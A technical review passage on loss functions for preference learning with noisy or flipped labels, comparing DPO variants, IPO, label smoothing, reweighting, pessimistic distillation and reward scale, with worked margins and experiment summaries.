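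A redescending loss can preserve preference strength. With γ = 1, Hölder-DPO's loss is the squared gap between the predicted probability and 1, apart from a constant. This loss is bounded and redescending, but like the logistic loss, it is minimized on average when the predicted probability equals the recorded frequency q. For any γ between 0 and 2, a pair with many labels gets a margin of log(q/(1 − q))/(2 − γ). Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 therefore only doubles every margin in this setting. The benefit of a larger γ has to come from comparisons that share parameters or have few labels.

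Fujisawa and colleagues trained a GPT-2 policy to write positive movie reviews, using comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward rose from 0.90 at γ = 1 to 0.94 at γ = 2 and 0.96 at γ = 6. Before flipping labels, they had labeled every pair according to the true rewards and dropped pairs whose rewards were close, so there was little information about preference strength to lose.

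Their theory makes a similar simplification by assuming that a model close to the truth gives flipped labels a probability near zero. That is reasonable when one response is clearly better. But when 60% of error-free annotators would choose A, even the true model gives a label for B a probability of 0.4, whether the label is an error or an honest choice. The paper acknowledges that its method treats the majority opinion as the target and minority opinions as noise, and warns against using it where minority opinions matter.

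### Labels from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested absolute error, and hence the sigmoid loss, on naturally occurring label errors. They asked a vision-language model which of two images showed a simulated robot arm closer to its goal, trained an explicit reward model on the answers, and used it to guide reinforcement learning. On four tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, absolute error and the logistic loss gave similar results.

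They suggest that the two losses did equally well because the errors followed a pattern. The vision-language model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Since the images came in random order, its errors went in both directions equally often and tended to cancel under either loss.

The labels may also have been too inaccurate for the choice of loss to matter. In a separate check, their accuracy was 59% and 55% on two of the tasks and 48% on the other two, where always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. No symmetric loss can help when half the labels are wrong, because the factor 1 − 2ε is then zero. The experiment also limited the harm from errors in the reward model, because Müller and Kudenko added its output to the task's true reward in a form that can speed up or slow down learning but not change which policy is best.

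## Soft labels and weights set pair by pair

Nearly all the losses described so far treat two comparisons alike if their margins are the same. That works if flips are equally likely everywhere, but some kinds of comparison are probably mislabeled more often than others. Suppose annotators flip 5% of labels on short responses and 35% on long ones, an average of 20%, and without these errors they would choose the better response 90% of the time in both groups. The labels then favor the better response 86% of the time for short responses and 62% for long ones. Likelihood correction with α = 0.2 gives an infinite margin for short responses and a margin of 0.85 for long ones, although the true margin is 2.20 in both groups.

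The labels alone can't reveal the difference, because different flip rates can produce the same recorded frequency and most pairs have only one label. To treat pairs differently, a method needs other evidence about each one, usually a model's prediction for the pair, sometimes combined with features such as response length.

### Grading pairs with ten reward models

Wang and colleagues trained ten explicit reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, each in a different random order. The models' preferences disagreed with about a quarter of the training labels. They then graded each pair by averaging the ten models' margins in favor of the recorded winner. A pair of near-identical follow-up questions about a running routine got a grade of 0.003, while a pair in which a refusal to give out a singer's home address beat a response that supplied one got 9.16.

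To check the grades, the team sorted held-out pairs by grade into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those with grades near zero and 95.6% of those in the highest group. The grades clearly help predict which labels another judge would dispute. But a disputed label isn't necessarily flipped, because when an annotator honestly prefers the response that most people reject, even a perfect reward model scores that response lower.

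The team then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out comparisons, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful for training. This result follows partly from the grading method, because those pairs had low grades precisely when the ten models, trained on the whole dataset, had learned the opposite order.

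Reversing every disputed label also goes too far. In the running example, it would leave 100 labels for A and none for B, so the margin would be infinite instead of 2.20. A soft label is safer. Wang and colleagues tried label smoothing separately on several tenths of the data. It helped on the lowest tenth and helped a good deal on the highest, but made almost no difference on the fourth, where the two responses are nearly tied.

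The gain on the highest tenth makes sense as regularization, because the ordinary loss had overfitted there and smoothing caps the margins. It is hard to explain as error correction, because the labels in this tenth are the least likely to be wrong. On near-ties, the margins probably never got close to the cap, so smoothing did little except shrink the gradient.

The full method smooths only the pairs with negative grades and also adds an adaptive margin to every pair, so its results don't show the effect of smoothing alone. The adaptive margin subtracts the pair's grade from z before computing the loss. (The printed formula puts the grade outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this description follows the Llama 2 reward models that the team cites.) One of their examples has a grade of −5.86, which makes its loss ℓ(z + 5.86). At a margin of zero, the gradient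 weight is then 0.003 instead of 0.5. Even without smoothing, the adaptive margin can therefore remove nearly all of the most disputed labels' influence on training.

### Replacing labels with predictions

Zhu and colleagues change the labels while training an explicit reward model. In their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, each comparison has a target probability y for the recorded winner, which starts at 1. After each pass over the data, the target moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

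y ← (1 − η)y + ησ(z),

where η is a step size between 0 and 1.

With a soft target, the gradient weight is y − σ(z), and the update multiplies it by 1 − η. In the language-model experiments η was 0.7, so each update cut the weight to 30% of its previous value. If the margins hardly moved, the weights in all later passes would add up to only 43% of the weight in the first, and the method would work much like stopping after about a pass and a half.

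The update shrinks every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't single out flipped labels. The weight falls from 0.95 to 0.29 for a flipped label at a margin of −3, and from 0.047 to 0.014 for a correct label at a margin of 3. The flipped label still has 20 times as much influence as the correct one, but both influence training only briefly.

The reward margin between two rarely compared options changes little because labels and rewards update at different speeds. In a small problem where each option has its own reward, the margin changes at a speed proportional to how often the two options appear together in the data, while the label changes at speed η for every pair. If a pair is rare, its label falls to the initial prediction of one half before the margin has changed much, and the gradient vanishes. If a pair is common, the margin reaches the value that fits the recorded frequency before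 the label has changed much. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a worthless option that could have gained an infinite lead from one lucky comparison now stays near its starting reward. For this to work, η must be large enough for labels to change faster than margins on rare pairs, but small enough for them to change more slowly on common ones. Training must also stop before the labels on common pairs drift too far.

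Few pairs repeat in a language-model dataset, so a "rare" comparison has to mean one that resembles few others. Zhu and colleagues tested this case on HH-RLHF responses with reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. They treated a six-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and sampled new labels from it with the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. They found the same difference in a simulation with 10 or 20 options, 60 comparisons and only one random seed.

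Neither experiment included label flips beyond the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, so both test overfitting. The team also returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, because a bad set of updated labels could harm the model. This keeps the validation loss from rising whatever the labels are, which may explain some of the steady improvement.

They also tried keeping the labels and weighting each comparison by the model's confidence in it. In theory this variant is better because training can converge to the true rewards, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse.

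### Predicting which pairs go wrong

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which applies likelihood correction with a separate α for each pair. A logistic regression predicts α from six numbers: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and rewards. If α exceeds one half, the loss reverses the label.

None of the six numbers depends on which response won. The regression can therefore identify error-prone pairs but not individual wrong labels, and it can fail to distinguish errors from weak preferences. It could even fit the running example's recorded frequency of 0.74 with a clean probability of 0.10 and a flip rate of 0.8. Only the regression's simplicity and a reasonable starting policy can rule out such mistakes. The paper's proof that the regression converges to the right answer assumes that the policy already predicts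 clean preferences exactly.

The team trained policies with 20% of the labels flipped and measured how often the policy's implicit reward ranked clean test pairs correctly. Accuracy was 77% to 85% when they trained the policy and the regression together from the start, but 97% to 99% when they gave the regression a head start.

With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO kept the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter policy at 70.8%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. But the test suited the method, because the researchers chose which labels to flip with another logistic model on the same kinds of features, flipping every label whose score passed a threshold. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but careless annotators are still unlikely to make such systematic errors.

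### Sound, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for pairs with no clear winner. For each comparison, it takes a weighted average of three losses: ℓ(z) for a sound label, ℓ(−z) for a flipped one, and ℓ(−|z|) for a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero from either side. To set the weights, it subtracts a running mean of the margins from the comparison's margin and divides by their running standard deviation. A result well above zero favors the loss for a sound label, one well below zero favors the loss for a flipped label, and one near zero favors the loss for a tie.

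Training begins with ordinary DPO and later stays close to it for any comparison where no state clearly dominates. The gradient treats the weights as constants, so training can't lower the loss by reclassifying pairs within an update. Cho and colleagues present the weights as a way to choose a training signal, not as calibrated probabilities.

Subtracting the mean can make the method lean towards "flipped" even when the policy agrees with the label. If margins average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.5 becomes −1. With equal starting weights and both of the method's temperatures set to 1, "flipped" then gets a weight of 79%. Some margins are always well below average, so the method will find apparent flips even in clean data.

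Measurements by Luo and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained DPO policies on UltraFeedback comparisons with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, then calculated how much weight PLC-DPO put on the reversed labels. That weight was 10% to 12% at every flip rate. The flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of it, the same as their share of the data.

Cho and colleagues report that their weights do distinguish flipped pairs from near-ties. Luo and colleagues, who propose a rival method, calculated the weights only for the final policy. But if their measurements are right, PLC-DPO's high win rates in the same experiment can't come from finding the flipped labels.

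### A reliability weight for each comparison

In Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, each comparison has a reliability w between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded label is

wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z).

This is likelihood correction with a separate α = 1 − w estimated for each comparison. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes the comparison, and a weight of 0 reverses its label.

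Because each pair has its own weight, maximizing the likelihood alone would set the weight to 1 wherever the policy agrees with the label and to 0 wherever it doesn't. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty rises as soon as the weight drops below 1 but eventually levels off, so the penalty for fully reversing a label is finite.

Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating each pair's weight and training the policy with those weights fixed. If the policy agrees with a label, or contradicts it only mildly, the weight is 1. A stronger contradiction lowers the weight, and repeated updates can lower it further. If the weight falls below a threshold, it drops to 0. Luo and colleagues divide the margins by their typical spread, because margins grow during training and would otherwise trigger more and more corrections. Unlike Cho and colleagues,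 they don't subtract the mean, so a negative value always means disagreement.

With the language-model settings used for RW-DPO, a label that the policy contradicts by twice the typical spread gets a weight of 0.66 after the first update. No weight can fall below 0.54, so in those experiments RW-DPO could remove nearly all of a label's influence but could not reverse the label.

The table shows how well the methods found flipped labels in the earlier simulations in which only clear preferences were flipped. Trimming is an older method that discards the labels with the highest loss.

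| Test and method | Flipped labels flagged | Sound labels flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Simulation, trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Simulation, PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Language model, RW-DPO | 30–31% | 11–13% | 24–50% |

In the simulations, RW-DPO was far more precise than PLC-DPO but no better than trimming. With a real language model and random flips, RW-DPO missed more than two thirds of the flipped labels, and at least half of its flags were wrong. It still did about twice as well as flagging at random.

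### What one label can reveal

Part of this failure is unavoidable, because even if the true rewards were known, a label for the worse response could be a flip or an honest minority choice. The table gives the expected numbers among 100 labels at a flip rate of 0.2.

| Clean probability | Labels for the worse response | Flips among them | Flips hidden among labels for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
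| 0.60 | 44 | 12 (27%) | 8 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 2 |
| 0.99 | 20.6 | 19.8 (96%) | 0.2 |

For the weakest preference, a label that favors the worse response is still more likely to be genuine than flipped, so the best guess is that none of the labels were flipped.

Luo and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose a label is equally likely to be sound or flipped, and the true margin d is known. Then the lowest possible error rate in deciding between the two from that one label is

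1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

This is the probability that an error-free annotator picks the lower-reward response. It is 40%, 10% and 1% for the three preferences in the table.

Classifying all n comparisons correctly is much harder. The error rate on each comparison has to be well below 1/n, so the true margins have to exceed log n. For 100,000 comparisons, log n is 11.5. At that margin, an annotator whose labels are never flipped would choose the less preferred response about once in 100,000 times. Preferences between ordinary chatbot responses are rarely that strong. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of finding every flip with any method falls to zero as the dataset grows.

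The limit applies only to finding individual flips. With enough labels and the right α, likelihood correction still recovers the margins without locating any.

### When a model's errors set the weights

All these methods depend, at least partly, on predictions from a model that learned from the same labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) explicitly alternates between using the current model to estimate the probability that each label is correct and training the model with those estimates as weights. *RE-PO* uses the same kind of algorithm with DPO and related losses. It includes a proof that the algorithm recovers the annotators' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, which is much of what the training is supposed to achieve.

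Suppose a model has learned from general questions that longer answers are better, but in the correct labels for arithmetic questions, the shorter answer is usually the preferred one. Training with the ordinary loss would soon correct the mistake. A method that gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions removes most of this correction, and a method that reverses those labels makes the mistake worse.

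How much worse depends on the method. If 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favor the wrong response, the ordinary loss leads to a prediction of 70%. Reversing the other 30% of labels pushes it to 100%. Iterative Data Smoothing doesn't exaggerate in this way, because its average target is a blend of the recorded frequency and the current prediction. But it can preserve an early mistake, since training stops once every label equals the model's prediction, and that can happen at any rewards. (Zhu and colleagues prove that training can come to rest only where all rewards are equal, but their proof assumes that all comparisons of the same two options share one soft label.)

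RW-DPO's likelihood also can't rule out that most labels are wrong, because reversing every recorded label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves it unchanged. The penalty and starting from ordinary DPO both favor the solution that keeps most labels, but they can't help if feature-dependent flips have already misdirected the initial fit.

Experiments with random flips are a weak test of this danger, because random flips contain no false pattern to learn. Luo and colleagues' simulations, which tied flips to an irrelevant feature, are a better test. When 40% of the labels were flipped this way and the features were skewed, no method recovered the right direction for the reward weights. Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO's weights remained stable in their checks for self-confirmation, but this doesn't rule it out, because a self-reinforcing error would also be stable.

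Training longer before using the weights helps up to a point. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiments, a second pass raised the share of flags that were correct from 17–42% to 24–50%. But if the model goes on to memorize the flipped labels, its predictions match them and can no longer be used to find them.

Wang and colleagues avoid repeated feedback by grading the pairs once and then training a new model. Their ten graders differ only in the order in which they saw the data, so they still share any bias in it. On held-out comparisons with the original human labels, reward models trained without reversing or smoothing any labels did better than those trained on the altered labels. The altered labels gave steadier results when GPT-4 supplied the test labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained on the original labels were overfitting to noise. But memorizing errors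 in the training set shouldn't help a model predict random errors in held-out labels. These models had more likely learned something that annotators do consistently, which could be a shared bias or a real preference that the ten graders had outvoted.

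## Conservative objectives: fixed target margins, robust reweighting and pessimism

Pair-by-pair methods must estimate which labels are unreliable, usually with a model trained on those same labels. Conservative objectives skip that step and limit how much uncertain evidence can change the rewards or the policy. The terms "conservative" and "robust" cover methods that have little in common. Conservative DPO is just DPO with label smoothing. IPO sets a finite target for every margin, distributionally robust optimization reweights the data to guard against a worst case, and pessimistic methods train the policy against the least favorable of several plausible reward models.

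### A finite target for every margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO (identity preference optimization) to fix a weakness in DPO. When all the labels for a pair agree, DPO pushes the losing response's probability to zero, however large β is. The team argues that explicit reward models suffer less from this in practice because they underfit, which keeps their rewards finite and so allows the KL penalty to still constrain the policy.

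Under IPO's squared loss, (z − ½)², training on a pair with a single label stops when the margin z reaches ½. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the winner's share of their combined probability rises to σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. In tests on problems with three options and two or three comparisons, the reference model had no effect on DPO's result at any β, while IPO's result stayed closer to the reference model as β grew. These tests involved no language model and no flipped labels.

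### Why flips only rescale IPO's margins

Suppose a fraction q of many labels favors A, and m is the margin in favor of A. The average loss is

q(m − ½)² + (1 − q)(m + ½)² = m² − (2q − 1)m + ¼,

which is lowest at m = q − ½. Random flips multiply the distance between the label frequency and one half by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply IPO's margin by exactly the same factor.

| Clean probability | IPO margin, clean labels | IPO margin, ε = 0.2 | Share kept by IPO | Share kept by the logistic loss |
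|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 60% | 29% |

The result also holds when comparisons share parameters, as long as the model can multiply all its rewards by a constant. Substituting m = (1 − 2ε)m′ turns the noisy loss into (1 − 2ε)² times the clean loss for m′, plus a constant. The best rewards on noisy labels are therefore the best rewards on clean labels multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 in the running example. With enough data, multiplying β by 0.6 as well gives the policy that clean labels would have produced.

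IPO gets this property by giving up Bradley–Terry rewards. Its margin for a 99% preference is barely larger than its margin for a 90% one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because log-odds increase as much from 98% to 99% as from 50% to 67%. But IPO can distort rankings even when every label is correct. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, A and B, IPO puts A ahead of C by 0.49 and B ahead of C by 0.80. Label flips shrink both leads by the same factor, so IPO still wrongly ranks B above A.

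A single factor also works only if the flip rate is the same for all comparisons. With the earlier rates of 5% for short responses and 35% for long ones, a clean margin of 0.40 becomes 0.36 and 0.12, and no single value of β corrects both.

### What rescaling cannot restore

With limited data, flips also make the margins less precise. Suppose the pair in the running example has ten labels, and its margin is the observed share for A minus one half. With clean labels, the margin averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.09. With flips, it averages 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Dividing by 0.6 brings the average back to 0.40 but raises the standard deviation to 0.23. Flips also raise the chance that A fails to come out ahead from 0.2% to 9%, and rescaling doesn't change that chance.

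With one label per pair and a model that can memorize, 26 of every 100 pairs end up with a margin of −½, which is wrong but limited in size, as with label smoothing. IPO is also sensitive to outliers, because its gradient weight, 1 − 2z, keeps growing as the margin moves further against the label. In the earlier one-parameter example with a flipped outlier, IPO's estimate is −0.01, which still has the wrong sign.

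*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out another odd effect of the fixed target. Suppose one label puts response 1 above response 2 and another puts response 2 above response 3. With a target margin of ½ for each labelled pair, IPO gives response 1 a lead of 1 over response 3. Adding a label that puts response 1 directly above response 3 should strengthen the case for this order, but it cuts the lead to 0.67, because the target for that pair is also ½.

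### Which comparisons gain weight in Dr. DPO

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for data that differ from its training set. It minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting of the comparisons within a certain KL divergence of equal weights. That reweighting gives each comparison a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/κ), where ℓ is its loss and κ is a positive constant that shrinks as the allowed divergence grows, so high-loss comparisons gain weight. At κ = 1, a comparison with a margin of −4 gets 55 times the weight of one with a margin of 4, before the usual gradient weight is applied. This is the wrong response if the first comparison's label is flipped, because it increases the influence of an incorrect label.

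Robust reweighting can be the right response to a shift in preferences, which is a different problem from label noise. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) optimizes over a set of preference models because the people who use a system may want different things from the people who labeled its training data. A comparison that the policy gets wrong may then reflect the preferences of an underrepresented group rather than a labeling mistake, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

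Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to high-loss comparisons. Its formula selects the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, and hence the lowest loss, so each weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/κ), where κ is their β′. In their example of two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and κ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0. They also describe the method as optimizing against the worst case, but the formula does the reverse. Dr. DPO is optimistic about the data, in that it gives more weight to comparisons whose labels the policy already fits, and this is useful when labels are flipped.

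The resulting loss is

L = −κ log(average of σ(z)^(1/κ)).

At the default setting, κ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the average predicted probability. Minimizing it over the whole dataset maximizes the average of σ(z), which is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss. Default Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimum as the sigmoid loss, including infinite margins, and the logarithm changes only the size of the step on each batch.

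Values of κ above 1 give Zhang and Sabuncu's family of losses for classifiers. With these losses, a pair that has many labels and its own margin gets κ/(κ − 1) times the margin it would get from the logistic loss. As with Hölder-DPO, this only changes the scale.

Wu and colleagues trained policies with 2.8 billion parameters directly on HH-RLHF comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons in which each policy's implicit reward was higher for the response labeled as preferred.

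| Flips added | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, regardless of the size of the margin, so Dr. DPO must have ranked more pairs correctly than DPO. But its lead was already 2.6 points before Wu and colleagues flipped any labels, and only 2.9 to 4.1 points afterwards. They interpret the initial lead as a sign that HH-RLHF already contained errors. It could equally come from less overfitting to labels that reflect honest minority preferences.

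The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred the Dr. DPO policy's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 56.7% of the time with no added flips and 61.7% of the time with 40% of the labels flipped. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the data, so something else probably changed the win rate by several points. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO at 40% flips, 61.7% to 49.0%, is still large. Dr. DPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32 for DPO, so greater drift from that model doesn't explain the lead.

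### Pessimism as a second KL penalty

Fisch and colleagues are cautious about the reward model rather than the individual comparisons. They first train an explicit reward model, then distill it into the policy by fitting the policy's implicit margins to the reward model's margins with a squared-error loss. This avoids DPO's infinite margins because the reward model's margins are finite.

A single reward model may still be wrong, so the pessimistic version considers a set of plausible ones. It scores each policy by its smallest gain over the reference model across the reward models in that set, after the usual KL penalty, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

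This involves another KL penalty. For any reward function, the best policy's gain over the reference model, net of the usual penalty, equals β times KL(reference ‖ policy). The least favorable reward model is therefore the one whose best policy is closest to the reference model by this measure, and the pessimistic choice is that policy. The argument assumes that the set of reward models also contains weighted averages of its members. If the set held only two reward models with exactly opposite preferences, the safest choice would be the reference model itself, which is not the best policy for either.

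Fisch and colleagues add the penalty γ · KL(reference ‖ policy) to the distillation loss, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over responses sampled from the policy, but this one averages over responses sampled from the reference model, so it rises steeply if the policy gives any of them a probability near zero. Even with only one reward model, the penalty can be interpreted as a form of pessimism that guards against every reward function whose margins are close enough to that model's.

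They also add the penalty to ordinary DPO, which gives a close relative of label smoothing. If the two responses in a pair are used in place of samples from the reference model, the penalty is −γ times the sum of their log-probabilities under the policy. With the winner's probability fixed, the loser's term equals (γ/β)z plus a constant. This is the label smoothing penalty with an assumed rate of γ/β, so at γ/β = 0.2 the margin z again stops growing at 1.39.

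Smoothing limits only the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely while the gap stays the same. Fisch and colleagues prove that a flexible policy can reach the minimum of the DPO loss while giving almost all its probability to text absent from the training data. The winner's term in the added penalty discourages this by keeping both responses reasonably likely.

### Biased summaries are not flipped labels

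Their main experiment tested a bias towards short or long summaries. A reward model trained on human comparisons relabeled every pair in a summarization dataset and later scored the policies. The team then drew training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full relabeled dataset.

When the longer summary won in at most half of the training comparisons, all the methods that used distillation earned significantly higher rewards than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). The best was generally a pessimistic method with five reward models, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the comparisons, distilling a single reward model without pessimism did best. Pessimistic DPO, which has the penalty but no distillation, showed no advantage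 over the distillation methods in any of these settings, so distillation seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

Every label in this experiment agreed with the model that scored the policies, so no labels were flipped and the bias came from the choice of pairs. This bias resembles a consistent taste for brevity among annotators far more than random errors, which favor no particular length. The five reward models also helped because the team knew which feature was skewed and could give each model a different skew. Random flips would affect all five subsets in much the same way. The team saw no gain from an ensemble built from checkpoints of a single reward model's training run.

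The results on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons are more relevant to ordinary label noise, because no bias was added to that dataset and its errors are the annotators' own. Pessimism brought at most a small improvement there. With Gemini as the judge, the five-model method beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, single-model distillation 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. Head to head, the five-model method beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and single-model distillation tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

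### Penalties on the size of rewards

A simpler way to keep margins finite is to add λz² to the logistic loss. At λ = 0.05, a memorized label's margin stops growing at 1.63, about the same as under label smoothing with α = 0.16. Smoothing adds the same penalty for every unit of margin, whereas the squared term adds little for the first units and more for each later one.

The penalty also makes the effect of label flips closer to a uniform rescaling of the margins. At λ = 0.05 and with many clean labels, preferences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 get margins of 0.29, 1.24 and 1.59. A flip rate of 0.2 lowers these to 0.17, 0.71 and 0.88, which is 60%, 57% and 55% of their clean values. Without the penalty, the same flip rate lowers the margin for the 0.99 preference to 29% of its clean value. But the penalty compresses strong preferences even when the labels are clean.

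Adding a large multiple of z² to the logistic loss produces approximately IPO's squared loss on a different scale, because the logistic loss is about 0.69 − z/2 + z²/8 near zero. Training with IPO therefore gives much the same rewards as training with a heavily penalized logistic loss. A fixed penalty on the model's parameters, added once for the whole dataset instead of once per comparison, has a further advantage over smoothing because its influence fades as labels accumulate.

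Some penalties on rewards don't limit the margin. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for text and images, tests a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in a pair. This centers the rewards around zero, but the penalty is zero for rewards of 10 and −10, even though their margin is 20. *BaseReward* leaves the penalty out of its default training after trying weights up to 0.1, but that result is not evidence against penalizing margins.

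*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) restrains the margin of an explicit reward model through a KL term in the training objective. It proves that the loss on each comparison has a single, finite minimum, and concludes that this prevents over-optimization. The proof assumes that the model's outputs for each comparison can take any value, so it rules out infinite confidence but not a wrong ranking. A model that memorized a flipped label would still prefer the wrong response, though by a smaller margin. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) instead constrains the network's internal representations by having the reward model share them with a component that predicts text.

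IPO acts like a strong margin penalty, so experiments that compare it with conservative DPO indirectly test penalties against smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two methods by training GPT-2 policies to write positive movie reviews, and Wu and colleagues included both in their HH-RLHF experiments. All of these policies learned directly from comparisons.

| Test | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO |
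|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 40% flipped: average reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% flipped: accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| HH-RLHF, no flips added: win rate (%) | 54.4 | 51.5 | 50.8 |

IPO ordered held-out comparisons better than conservative DPO, but the policies it produced were no better, and both methods scored below ordinary DPO on reward and win rate. IPO's weak result on movie reviews, where DPO trained on clean labels scored 0.99, may be partly due to a β that was too large. At a flip rate of 0.4, the right β for IPO is a fifth of its value on clean labels, so a β chosen without accounting for the noise would keep the policy much too close to the reference model.

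## Do these methods improve calibration or only change the reward scale?

A loss that makes every reward larger or smaller can change a model's confidence and its policy, but developers can get the same effect by changing one number. For example, a smaller β might have fixed IPO's weak result on movie reviews without a new loss. Most comparisons between these methods raise the same question of whether changing the scale would have been enough.

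### Why scale is cheap to change

For the best policy, halving every reward is the same as doubling β. This follows directly from the objective that the policy π has to maximize:

J(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. Multiplying every reward and β by the same constant multiplies J by that constant for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

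The objective also leads to the earlier formula for the best policy. Let π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives the two responses in the running example equal probability, and β is 1. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model then picks A over B 74% of the time, and one trained on the smoothed reward model does so 64% of the time. Lowering β to 0.57 for the smoothed reward model raises its policy's rate to 74%. Lowering β to 0.48 for the ordinary reward model raises its policy's rate to 90%, the share of error-free annotators who would choose A.

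The same trade exists in DPO if the policy is flexible enough to reach any margin, because the log-probability ratios are the margins divided by β. But β is part of the DPO loss, so changing it requires retraining.

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the scale of its rewards. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Standardizing rewards, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, also cancels any common factor. But it preserves relative spacing, so a gap between two rewards that was three times as large as another gap stays three times as large.

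### When low variance slows training

Reward size can affect how fast training approaches the best policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy improves slowly when reward variance is low, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Reward variance measures how much the reward varies among responses that the current policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every reward cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this lower bound by a factor of about 1.6 if everything else stays the same.

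Developers can usually undo a pure change of reward scale during policy training. Halving both the rewards and the KL penalty coefficient β halves the gradient, so doubling the learning rate restores the original step in plain gradient ascent. Uneven spacing between rewards is harder to undo. If a reward model assigns nearly the same reward to the responses a policy usually produces, and a very different reward to responses it almost never produces, standardizing over both groups leaves the rewards for the likely responses close together.

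Razin and colleagues' experiments concern spacing of this kind, because they put all their explicit reward models on a common scale. They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used the existing reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. One of their reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar rewards, with a variance of 0.11. The reward models they trained on comparisons ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations rest on only a few reward models, one of which was built to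 have low variance.

Flipped labels could cause some of this problem, because they shrink the reward gaps for clear preferences more than for weak ones. A loss that restored the original gaps might then speed up training even with standardized rewards.

### Which losses change more than the scale

The table gives the margin each loss would learn for the running example from many labels, with ε and any assumed rate equal to 0.2. To show whether the losses differ in more than scale, the last two columns give what each model would predict for preferences of 0.60 and 0.99 after all its margins are multiplied by the constant that brings the running example's margin to 2.20.

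| Loss | Margin in the running example | Rescaled prediction for a 0.60 preference | Rescaled prediction for a 0.99 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
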